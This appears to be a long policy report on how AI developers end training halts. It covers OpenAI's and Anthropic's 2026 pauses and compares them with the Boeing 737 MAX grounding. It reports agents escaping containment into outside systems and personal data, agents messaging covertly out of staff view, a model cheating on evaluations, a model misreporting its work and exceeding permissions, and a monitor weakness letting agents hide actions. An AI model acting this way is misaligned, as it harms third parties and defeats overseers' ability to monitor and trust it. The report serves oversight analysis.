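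NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Public First's election spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Public First won 10 of its 17 congressional races. Leading the Future won 41 of 48, but many of those candidates held safe seats, and it lost several expensive, risky races. Leading the Future had more success in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. He lost his primary even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

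Infobae quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action as saying that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The election figures contradict this, although they include spending by individuals as well as companies. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing the New York Times, also reported that OpenAI president Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September.

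The two networks disagreed chiefly about whether Congress should pass a single national rule that overrides state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Neither campaigned on training halts, but if a federal law replaced California's and dropped its duty to follow published safety frameworks, a developer could ignore its own halt clause at less legal risk. There is no evidence so far that campaign money has lifted or prevented a halt.

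### Rewording the threshold

A company that sets its own rules can avoid this effort by changing how it reads them. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy matched dangerous capabilities with levels of protection. One of these, the ASL-3 security standard, applied to models that might help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic had not met the standard for a model that needed it, the policy required the company to pause training of any model at least as capable. The wording of the standard therefore affected whether training would halt.

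On 14 May 2025 Anthropic shortened the list of attackers that its ASL-3 standard had to stop. The list no longer included "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process a model's parameters. It also left out staff acting for a foreign state. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under ASL-3 protections.

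Anthropic listed the amendment in its public record of policy versions as a change to the scope of the standard. There is a decent argument for the change, because stopping a trusted engineer from stealing a file he needs for his work is one of the hardest problems in security, and a standard that no company can meet protects nobody. But the problem was already hard when Anthropic wrote the earlier version, and insiders are among the people best placed to steal a model.

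Anthropic has more than once reworded its threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the October 2024 version, a model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In March 2025 the company split these into two thresholds so that it could attach heavier safeguards to the acceleration threshold. Under the February 2026 version, the test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

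A model could pass the old test long before the new one. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes faster by a factor of

**1 / (1 − p)**

If junior researchers do a fifth of the work, replacing them all makes research only 1.25 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over half the work. This calculation probably understates the effect, because cheap AI researchers might also run experiments that nobody would have hired a person to run. Even so, the new wording gives Anthropic more room before it reaches any trigger. It is also arguably a better measure of danger, because a sudden doubling of progress might harm people outside the company, while replacing junior staff would not.

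OpenAI has read a safeguard trigger more narrowly without changing its wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required at that level to guard against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute concerned release, but a company could read a halt clause in the same way.

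### Choosing the measurement

Even if a trigger's wording stays fixed, someone has to decide how to score the tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

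| How to score a cheating attempt | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A developer that had promised to halt at 40 hours, an ordinary working week, could have kept training under the first rule but would have had to stop under the other two.

Each rule is defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work, because a model that cheated didn't do it. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing what the model would have done had it tried honestly, but it also removes the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit, which a cautious company might want to base a halt on. METR published all three figures but did not regard them as robust, and OpenAI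 did not choose among them. A developer that ran the same test privately could report only the lowest figure without misstating it.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to choose its own way to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. The company said the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

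People who work with a model every day may judge it better than a test that has become too easy for it. But the survey covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for Anthropic, whose training plans depended on the result. Anthropic made the result matter less by promising to prepare the kind of risk report that the threshold would have required, whatever the survey found. The threshold changed less than three weeks after the model came out.

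### Deciding what counts as training

A company can also lift a halt for part of its work while saying that the halt continues. OpenAI's August pause, for example, exempted smaller runs, which the company justified as a way to test its safeguards.

Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. Anthropic had to train a classifier to satisfy the Commerce Department in June, and a rule against all training would have blocked that fix.

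But a company can easily widen this exception. Suppose its halt covers runs above 100 units of computing power, and its next planned run needs 200. It could instead do four runs of 50, each starting from the parameters the last one produced, and end up with much the same model. If it also measured the model's behaviour along the way, it could call the result a safety experiment. To prevent this, the company would have to add up all the computing power used on one line of models, whatever each run was for.

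Companies have already used labels in a similar way outside training. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report, a spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model. That may have been accurate, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time, but it shows how a rule can stop applying to a model when the developer puts that model in another category.

### Declaring the safeguards sufficient

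A company can end a halt caused by failed safeguards by showing that they now work. The evidence it needs depends on the standard it has to meet. In June officials reportedly first asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass. By the end of the month they had accepted a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases.

If 99 per cent of attempts are blocked and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated misuse. It also wrote that when a request does get through, the answer may be too vague to help an attacker. The larger limitation is that the 99 per cent figure covers only one technique, which Amazon had already found and reported. It is very weak evidence about techniques that nobody has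 reported yet.

Anthropic says it keeps a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small jailbreak usually gets the user one of those requests and nothing dangerous. On this view, the Amazon jailbreak only allowed ordinary defensive work, and the sensible fix was to widen the margin. The wider margin made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, what changed between 12 and 30 June was mostly what the government knew and had received.

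The company also began drafting an industry scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what a user could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale might have shortened the June dispute. Most of those drafting it are companies that build models, sell them or own shares in a developer, so their regulators would do well to check the scoring.

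The first of the four compares a jailbreak with the tools already available, including other AI models. The same jailbreak of the same model therefore scores lower as rivals release stronger models, which the drafters may not intend. After six months, a company waiting out a halt under such a scale could find that its unchanged safeguards had become good enough because other companies' products had become more dangerous.

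### Rewriting the policy

A company can also replace the rule. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or below, so OpenAI had to have the safeguards in place and score the remaining risk. The halt clause in the April 2025 version requires only that OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, though other parts of the framework require more. OpenAI described the new version as having a sharper focus and clearer guidance for its staff.

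Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further by making some of the company's restraint depend on having a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic gave its reasons at length and had to answer critics who did the same. Public rewrites invite that kind of argument, and California's law adds to it by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

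Quieter ways of lifting a halt or narrowing its trigger get much less scrutiny, because nobody outside the company sees how it scored a cheating attempt on an internal test or which runs it decided were too small to count. A company under pressure would have reason to change its measurements rather than its policy, so that it had nothing to announce.

### Telling a correction from a convenience

Rules for a new technology will often be wrong, and a company that could never correct them would sometimes halt for no reason. Outsiders therefore need to be able to judge a particular change. It helps to ask whether the company made the change before it knew the result, whether the same change could also have made the rule stricter, whether somebody outside the company confirmed it, and whether the company would accept it from a rival.

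| Question | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Fable 5's return to sale, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | Probably not | In part |
| Could it have tightened the rule? | No | Yes |
| Did an outsider confirm it? | Not publicly | Yes, with reservations |
| Acceptable from a rival? | Doubtful | Probably |

Anthropic's change to its security standard looks bad. The company must have been well advanced in testing Opus 4 when it removed insiders from the attackers the standard covers, and it had every reason to expect that the standard would soon apply. Removing attackers can only make the standard easier to meet. If OpenAI had made the same edit a week before releasing a model of similar ability, people at Anthropic would surely have noticed the timing. None of this proves that the edit was wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have failed the original standard,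 or whether its security engineers had been asking for the change for months. Anthropic could have settled much of this by asking an outside security assessor what it would have taken to comply with the older wording.

The return of Fable 5 does better. Anthropic had warned at the launch, before the government objected, that narrow jailbreaks would occur and it was defending mainly against broad ones. It proposed its severity scale after the order, which counts against it. But the scale could also work against the company, since a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of attack would score high on it, and the new classifier made the product stricter. CAISI tested the safeguards, and a government department that had no duty to lift the restrictions lifted them. However, CAISI's opinion reached the public through Anthropic, and CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary was negotiating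 with the company. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks would have protected OpenAI just as well, and the company invited competitors to help draft the scale.

A developer could prepare for these questions too. It might run an informal test, see that a model would cross the line, change the rule, and only then run the official test. Asking whether the change came before the result is therefore useful only if outsiders can see when the developer first measured the model, including in tests it called preliminary. The question about rivals is easier to use. A developer could write down in advance which rule changes it would object to if a competitor made them, and outsiders could compare that list with what the developer does during its own halt.

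## What happened when developers halted training in 2026?

OpenAI held back training of its most capable models three times between July and October 2026, and Anthropic held back training twice. Each company chose what to stop and, whenever a halt ended, decided for itself that it was safe to resume. OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which cost it sales but did not stop the model's development.

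| Halt | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest run | One planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, training environments | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk settings | Several weeks |
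| Anthropic, next base model | The start of pre-training | At least six weeks, until January at the earliest |

### Two weeks in August

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and got into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services that OpenAI did not name. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

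OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did not give the dates of the pause and was inconsistent about the cause. Its announcement cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The cause matters because the Preparedness Framework has a halt clause for a Critical model but does not appear to have one for an attack by the company's own agents. So if the attack was the trigger, OpenAI had no published condition to meet before lifting the pause.

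Work on customer products continued, as did smaller training runs and tests, but the disruption lasted longer than the two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of research jobs to more secure systems. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said that day, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

OpenAI made the decision to resume itself and mentioned no outside approval. To support the decision, it described the safeguards it had built: stronger isolation for code that models write, network controls meant to keep a single break-in from opening a path to the internet, and continuous simulated attacks. It also extended its monitoring, which had previously covered only the jobs it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each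 token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

That list is mostly new equipment, with few measurements of how well it worked. But a later finding makes a two-week repair more believable. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, part of the repair was to extend to its own research a kind of protection it already used for customers.

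The pause came at a bad time financially, because OpenAI had paid to train Astra but had not yet sold it. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, a small sum for a company of its size. The monitoring may eventually cost more, since OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. A developer that spent $100 million a month running such models would pay another $20 million a month for monitoring, or $120 million over six months. The invented firm in the earlier example lost the same amount of margin in the first month of its halt. A company that wanted only to look careful could have paused for two weeks without changing its monitoring.

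### The largest run waits until 28 August

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. It disclosed the restart on 1 September, the same day it classed Astra as Critical, and began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI had committed to a release of some kind before it finished assessing how dangerous Astra was. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its Astra work but would eventually release the model.

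When OpenAI restarted its largest run, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Moving a run to a more secure system takes engineers' time, and a company will naturally spend that time first on the run it most needs. That order is sensible, but it is also what one would expect if commercial value had influenced it, and OpenAI's public account doesn't show whether it did.

The evidence for restarting included tests of Astra. In one, a review system blocked an action by the model, and OpenAI checked whether Astra stopped, looked for a safer alternative, or tried to get round the block. Astra never tried to get round it. But the run was going to train Astra's successors, which couldn't be tested before they existed. OpenAI therefore had to rely partly on Astra's results, which apply to the successors only if further training doesn't change the tested behaviour.

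The run stayed on hold for at least ten days after the August announcement. The hold had begun earlier, but OpenAI did not say when. The commercial cost was probably modest, because OpenAI was about to start selling a new flagship, and a delay to its successor would not affect customers for some time.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, OpenAI had another containment failure. In a training task, an agent had to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause that followed to a different set of incidents, but OpenAI's report linked it to this one.

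OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running normally. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched two more models that week, GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quoted OpenAI's written safety argument, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. OpenAI had made network isolation one of its new requirements only a month earlier, so the August repair was incomplete. The second assumption held up, since an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached staff three minutes later. Before the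 July attack, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for months on a board that its employees didn't know about.

This time OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It did not set a pass mark. It also abandoned the affected run, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, and planned to start again with more measures against such behaviour. It therefore lost the computing power it had already used on the run.

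For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Its maintainers have since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the halt also made some other companies' systems safer.

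OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that it had found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and invisible to its monitoring. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that would set off an alarm.

OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, but most of the work may have stopped for less time. The company stopped one run on 20 September, then decided on the wider pause and included it in a report of 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between six and 11 days.

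The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. OpenAI was negotiating with investors during those weeks, and by 6 November it had received about $11 billion. Investors may well have known privately that training had resumed. In the two-firm game described earlier, waiting is worthwhile only if each firm can see what the other is doing, but rival developers relying on public statements during those three weeks would have thought that OpenAI was still waiting.

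### What outside reviewers checked

Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, had each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in a trial of embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors get access similar to an employee's. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they were always escorted and used devices that stayed on the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October that in three weeks they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

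OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. It is also unclear whether "production safeguards" covers all the research systems in which training takes place. The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed.

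The review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so it is not direct evidence of the state of OpenAI's systems on 1 October. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring during the review and said the reviewers' findings helped.

The review is still relevant to the September restart because OpenAI's safety argument depended heavily on monitoring. The quick alarm on 20 September is good evidence that the monitors catch an agent that doesn't try to hide, and nobody has reported that this one tried. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch an agent using a weakness of the kind METR and Redwood found. If the reviewers had repeated their tests in late September, the public would have known whether that weakness was still there. OpenAI's account of the restart relied on its own testing.

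### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that month's pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in it than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also did things it did not have permission to do, without first checking with the user.

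OpenAI based this decision on its own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in one respect, since it was less likely to stop before finishing a job. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that keeps to its limits and one that pushes through obstacles.

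OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but this was not a training halt. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI never announced a condition for releasing the model, and it may never need one, because it can sell an improved version under another name.

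The decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI will give up income for safety. It dropped a launch shortly before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, and in the same week that it was reported to be seeking at least $30 billion. But it gave up less than that timing implies, because customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks, and the even newer Sol and Luna. Even a company with no interest in safety might also have held back an agent that misreports its own work, to protect its reputation with paying customers.

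GPT-6.1 Astra also casts doubt on the evidence for the August restart. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within limits on what it was allowed to do, but GPT-6.1 was worse at this. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 came from the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, but either way, a good result for one version was an unreliable guide to the next.

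### Anthropic's paused environments and late pre-training

Anthropic's first halt followed failures in its own testing. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test systems connected to the internet, although Anthropic had asked for them to be offline. Four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. One model, given an impossible task, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic told those affected and said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

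Anthropic then suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Sales and other training continued. According to Beijing Business Today, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described the pause as several weeks long. Anthropic itself made the decision to restart, while it was preparing for its listing. Outsiders have very little information about why it thought the environments were safe to use again, compared with what they have about OpenAI's September pause.

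The second halt is larger and has not ended. Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier base model. Reuters described this as a pause of more than a month in training the company's next flagship. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei moved the start from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Taken literally, the Reuters wording would mean that training had been due to begin by September. More likely, Reuters and Amodei were describing the same postponement. In that case, the prospectus gave the expected length of the delay before the original start date, and no training run stopped partway through.

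Anthropic and Amodei gave somewhat different reasons for the delay. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that it wanted better protection against theft of its intellectual property, including the model's weights (its parameters). Amodei said more broadly that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it could meet at the time. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The prospectus also described the test failures, but the measures Anthropic attributed to them were the suspended tests and the paused environments, not the delay.

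Smaller research runs have continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has used the delay to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company also trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has repaired more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

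Amodei has not said publicly how much progress by January would be enough to avoid an extension. Progress can't be judged from the number of repairs alone, because 18,000 repairs could cover nearly all of the weaknesses or a small part of them.

The company told investors about the delay before its share sale in November. The January date and the possibility of an extension became public 11 days after the shares began trading. Buyers in the offering therefore knew about the delay, but perhaps not how long it might last.

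In the same essay, Amodei announced a smaller restriction that would apply every time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. The company will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work in the meantime. This voluntary wait is about a fifth as long as the roughly 60 to 90 days he wants US law to require of the whole industry in such cases. Still, Anthropic set the length before it knew how inconvenient the rule would be, which it did not do for its other halts.

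### Did commercial pressure shorten the halts?

If these companies always put income first, they probably would not have halted when they did. OpenAI announced a pause and cancelled a launch while it was seeking billions of dollars. Anthropic disclosed a delay to its next flagship model weeks before the largest share sale on record. OpenAI also discarded a training run and took on continuing monitoring costs, and some Anthropic engineers no longer work on more capable models.

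Some of this is less impressive on a second look. A company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI might have lost more customers by continuing as normal than by stopping, so a purely selfish board could have ordered the same pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the thezvi blog, that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances.

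The larger problem is that these halts cost the developers little. The hypothetical firm in the earlier example lost only 4 per cent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first month of its halt, and its losses became heavy only later. OpenAI's two pauses of reinforcement learning lasted less than a month each, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in the sixth month of a halt. Anthropic's longer delay has not yet kept a finished model from its customers.

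A halt can also be short because the repair was quick. This explanation fits September better than August. In September the fault was specific, the monitors had caught it, and OpenAI said beforehand what it would do before resuming. The August pause covered a much wider set of weaknesses, and three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent got through the network restrictions that OpenAI had just strengthened. When OpenAI then attacked its own systems, its agents escaped by several routes. OpenAI had evidently overestimated the security of its systems in August. Managers in a hurry could have caused that mistake, but careful engineers working on something very complicated could equally have made it.

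### Evidence that would settle it

Telling a hurried restart from a mistaken one would take OpenAI's internal records, not just its public statements. At the start of each pause, OpenAI presumably had a list of necessary repairs and an estimate of how long they would take. Suppose a list had 40 items and the company restarted with 31 finished. If engineers had found the other nine unnecessary, they would have written down why. If the nine disappeared from the list in the week before a product launch or an investor meeting, commercial pressure would be the better explanation. It would also help to know whether anyone responsible for safety argued for more time, and who overruled them.

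Better testing could show whether a repair was good enough, whatever the motive for ending the halt. One method uses two teams that look for weaknesses without talking to each other. Say the first team finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team caught 4 of the first team's 12, or a third, so its 10 are probably about a third of everything there is to find:

**Estimated total = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30**

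Together the teams have found 18 different weaknesses, so about 12 remain. If 9 of the 10 had overlapped, the estimate would be about 13 in total, and the teams would already have found all of them. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice some are easier than others and teams tend to find the same easy ones, so the true number remaining is usually higher than the estimate. Still, a developer that published this figure before restarting would tell outsiders more than one that said only that it had repaired everything it found. METR and Redwood could act as one of the teams and also check earlier repairs.

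Five halts at two companies are still too few to show whether developers tend to restart training just before launches and funding rounds, especially since large AI companies now have one or the other in most months.

Anthropic's decision in January may provide more evidence. If the company starts pre-training on schedule, that will fit both explanations, unless it also publishes the standard it set and evidence of having met it. Extending the halt would be more informative, because most staff can't sell all their shares until mid-May and a further delay would carry the halt into the period when its cost begins to climb steeply. If Anthropic extended the halt under those conditions, with no incident to force the decision, it would be difficult to argue that income had determined the date.

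## What does the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX show?

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were mostly short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Boeing did not have that choice after March 2019, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded its 737 MAX airliner following two crashes that killed 346 people. Only the FAA could lift the order, and it took 20 months to do so, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). Boeing lost billions of dollars and repeatedly forecast an earlier return, but there is little sign that either sped up the process. It had more success in getting rules interpreted or changed in its favour, both before the crashes and in 2022.

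### Two crashes and a late order

Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus, which in 2011 had a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and put larger engines on its existing 737 instead. The 737 sat too low for them, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher up, which tended to make the nose rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

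The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could correct this with switches on their controls, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS would push the nose down again, by a fixed amount each time. After several rounds, the stabiliser could be so far out of position that pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column (FAA, 2020).

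Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, and the MAX kept flying. Neither the FAA's order nor Boeing's bulletin to pilots mentioned MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

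By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA announced that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, called President Donald Trump the same day to assure him that the MAX was safe. The next morning Boeing staff showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, the overlaid paths of the two flights. They also told him that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showed the wing flaps were retracted, the only setting in which MCAS operates. Bahrami told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m.

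All these regulators knew of the same two crashes, but the FAA waited for data linking them, while the others acted on suspicion. The United States grounded the aircraft about a day after Muilenburg assured the president that it was safe, partly because Boeing's own safety staff had brought the FAA the evidence against it.

### What the grounding cost Boeing

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
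| Revenue | $101.1bn | $76.6bn | $58.2bn |
| Net result | $10.5bn profit | $0.6bn loss | $11.9bn loss |
| Operating cash flow | $15.3bn | −$2.4bn | −$18.4bn |
| Debt at year end | $13.8bn | $27.3bn | $63.6bn |

The figures for the first two years are from Boeing (2020), and the 2020 revenue and cash flow are from Boeing (2021). The 2020 loss is from Asian Aviation, and the year-end debt is from AviationPros' *New Delay in 777X Swells Massive Boeing Loss in 2020*. The 2020 column exaggerates the effect of the grounding, because the pandemic stopped most air travel that year and Boeing also took a $6.5 billion charge on a different aircraft, the delayed 777X.

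The figures for 2019 are a better guide. Boeing delivered 380 commercial aircraft, down from 806 the year before, and its commercial division went from an operating profit of $7.8 billion to a loss of $6.7 billion. The defence and services divisions together made $5.3 billion, which kept the company's total loss small. David Calhoun, who succeeded Muilenburg, said the strength of these businesses gave Boeing the money to follow "a thorough and disciplined recovery process".

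In January 2020 Boeing estimated the total cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, more than one and a half times its 2018 pre-tax profit. FlightGlobal broke this down into $8.3 billion in concessions to customers, $6.3 billion in higher aircraft production costs, and $4 billion for the upcoming factory shutdown and slow restart. Fortune (2020) reported that some analysts thought even the total was too low. The concessions were large because airlines were losing money too. Southwest, the biggest operator of the MAX, estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 operating income by $830 million.

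Boeing raised the cost of waiting by continuing to build 42 aircraft a month that it could not deliver, since airlines pay much of an aircraft's price only on delivery. Nine months at that rate comes to 378 aircraft, close to the 400 or so that Boeing had in storage by early 2020. The value of its inventories rose by $14 billion in 2019. Boeing suspended production in January 2020 but still had about 450 undelivered MAX jets when the grounding ended, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). AirInsight reported that most analysts expected Boeing to need until the end of 2022 to deliver them all.

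Boeing had a legitimate reason to continue production during the grounding, since a factory that stops loses skilled workers and may bankrupt its suppliers. But it was also betting on early approval, and each month without approval left it with another 42 aircraft to store and a stronger reason to want the order lifted. An AI developer that signs contracts for more computing capacity during a training halt makes a similar bet, and also gives itself a stronger reason to want the halt lifted.

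Boeing could wait out the grounding because lenders trusted it. In 2019 it borrowed $25.4 billion, repaid $12.2 billion and paid shareholders $4.6 billion in dividends, more than in 2018. It paid $1.2 billion of those dividends in the last quarter, when its main product had been out of service for more than six months. A company in danger of running out of cash would probably have stopped the dividend sooner. So although the grounding severely tested Boeing's finances in 2019, the company could still choose whose claims to pay.

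### Forecasts, warnings and a meeting in December

In July 2019 Boeing told investors it expected regulators to approve the aircraft's return to service early in the fourth quarter, and warned that a longer delay might force it to cut production further or stop it temporarily. Regulators had still not approved the return in November, when Boeing said it hoped to have its software fixes approved by mid-December.

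On 12 December Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA that summer, called Muilenburg to a meeting. The FAA had already told lawmakers by email that Boeing's timetable was "not realistic", and that Dickson wanted to address a perception that some of Boeing's public remarks were meant to hurry the agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief as American pushes off return*, Dickson told Muilenburg at the meeting to focus on sending the FAA good data on time, and said that Boeing had to meet every certification requirement before the aircraft returned to service.

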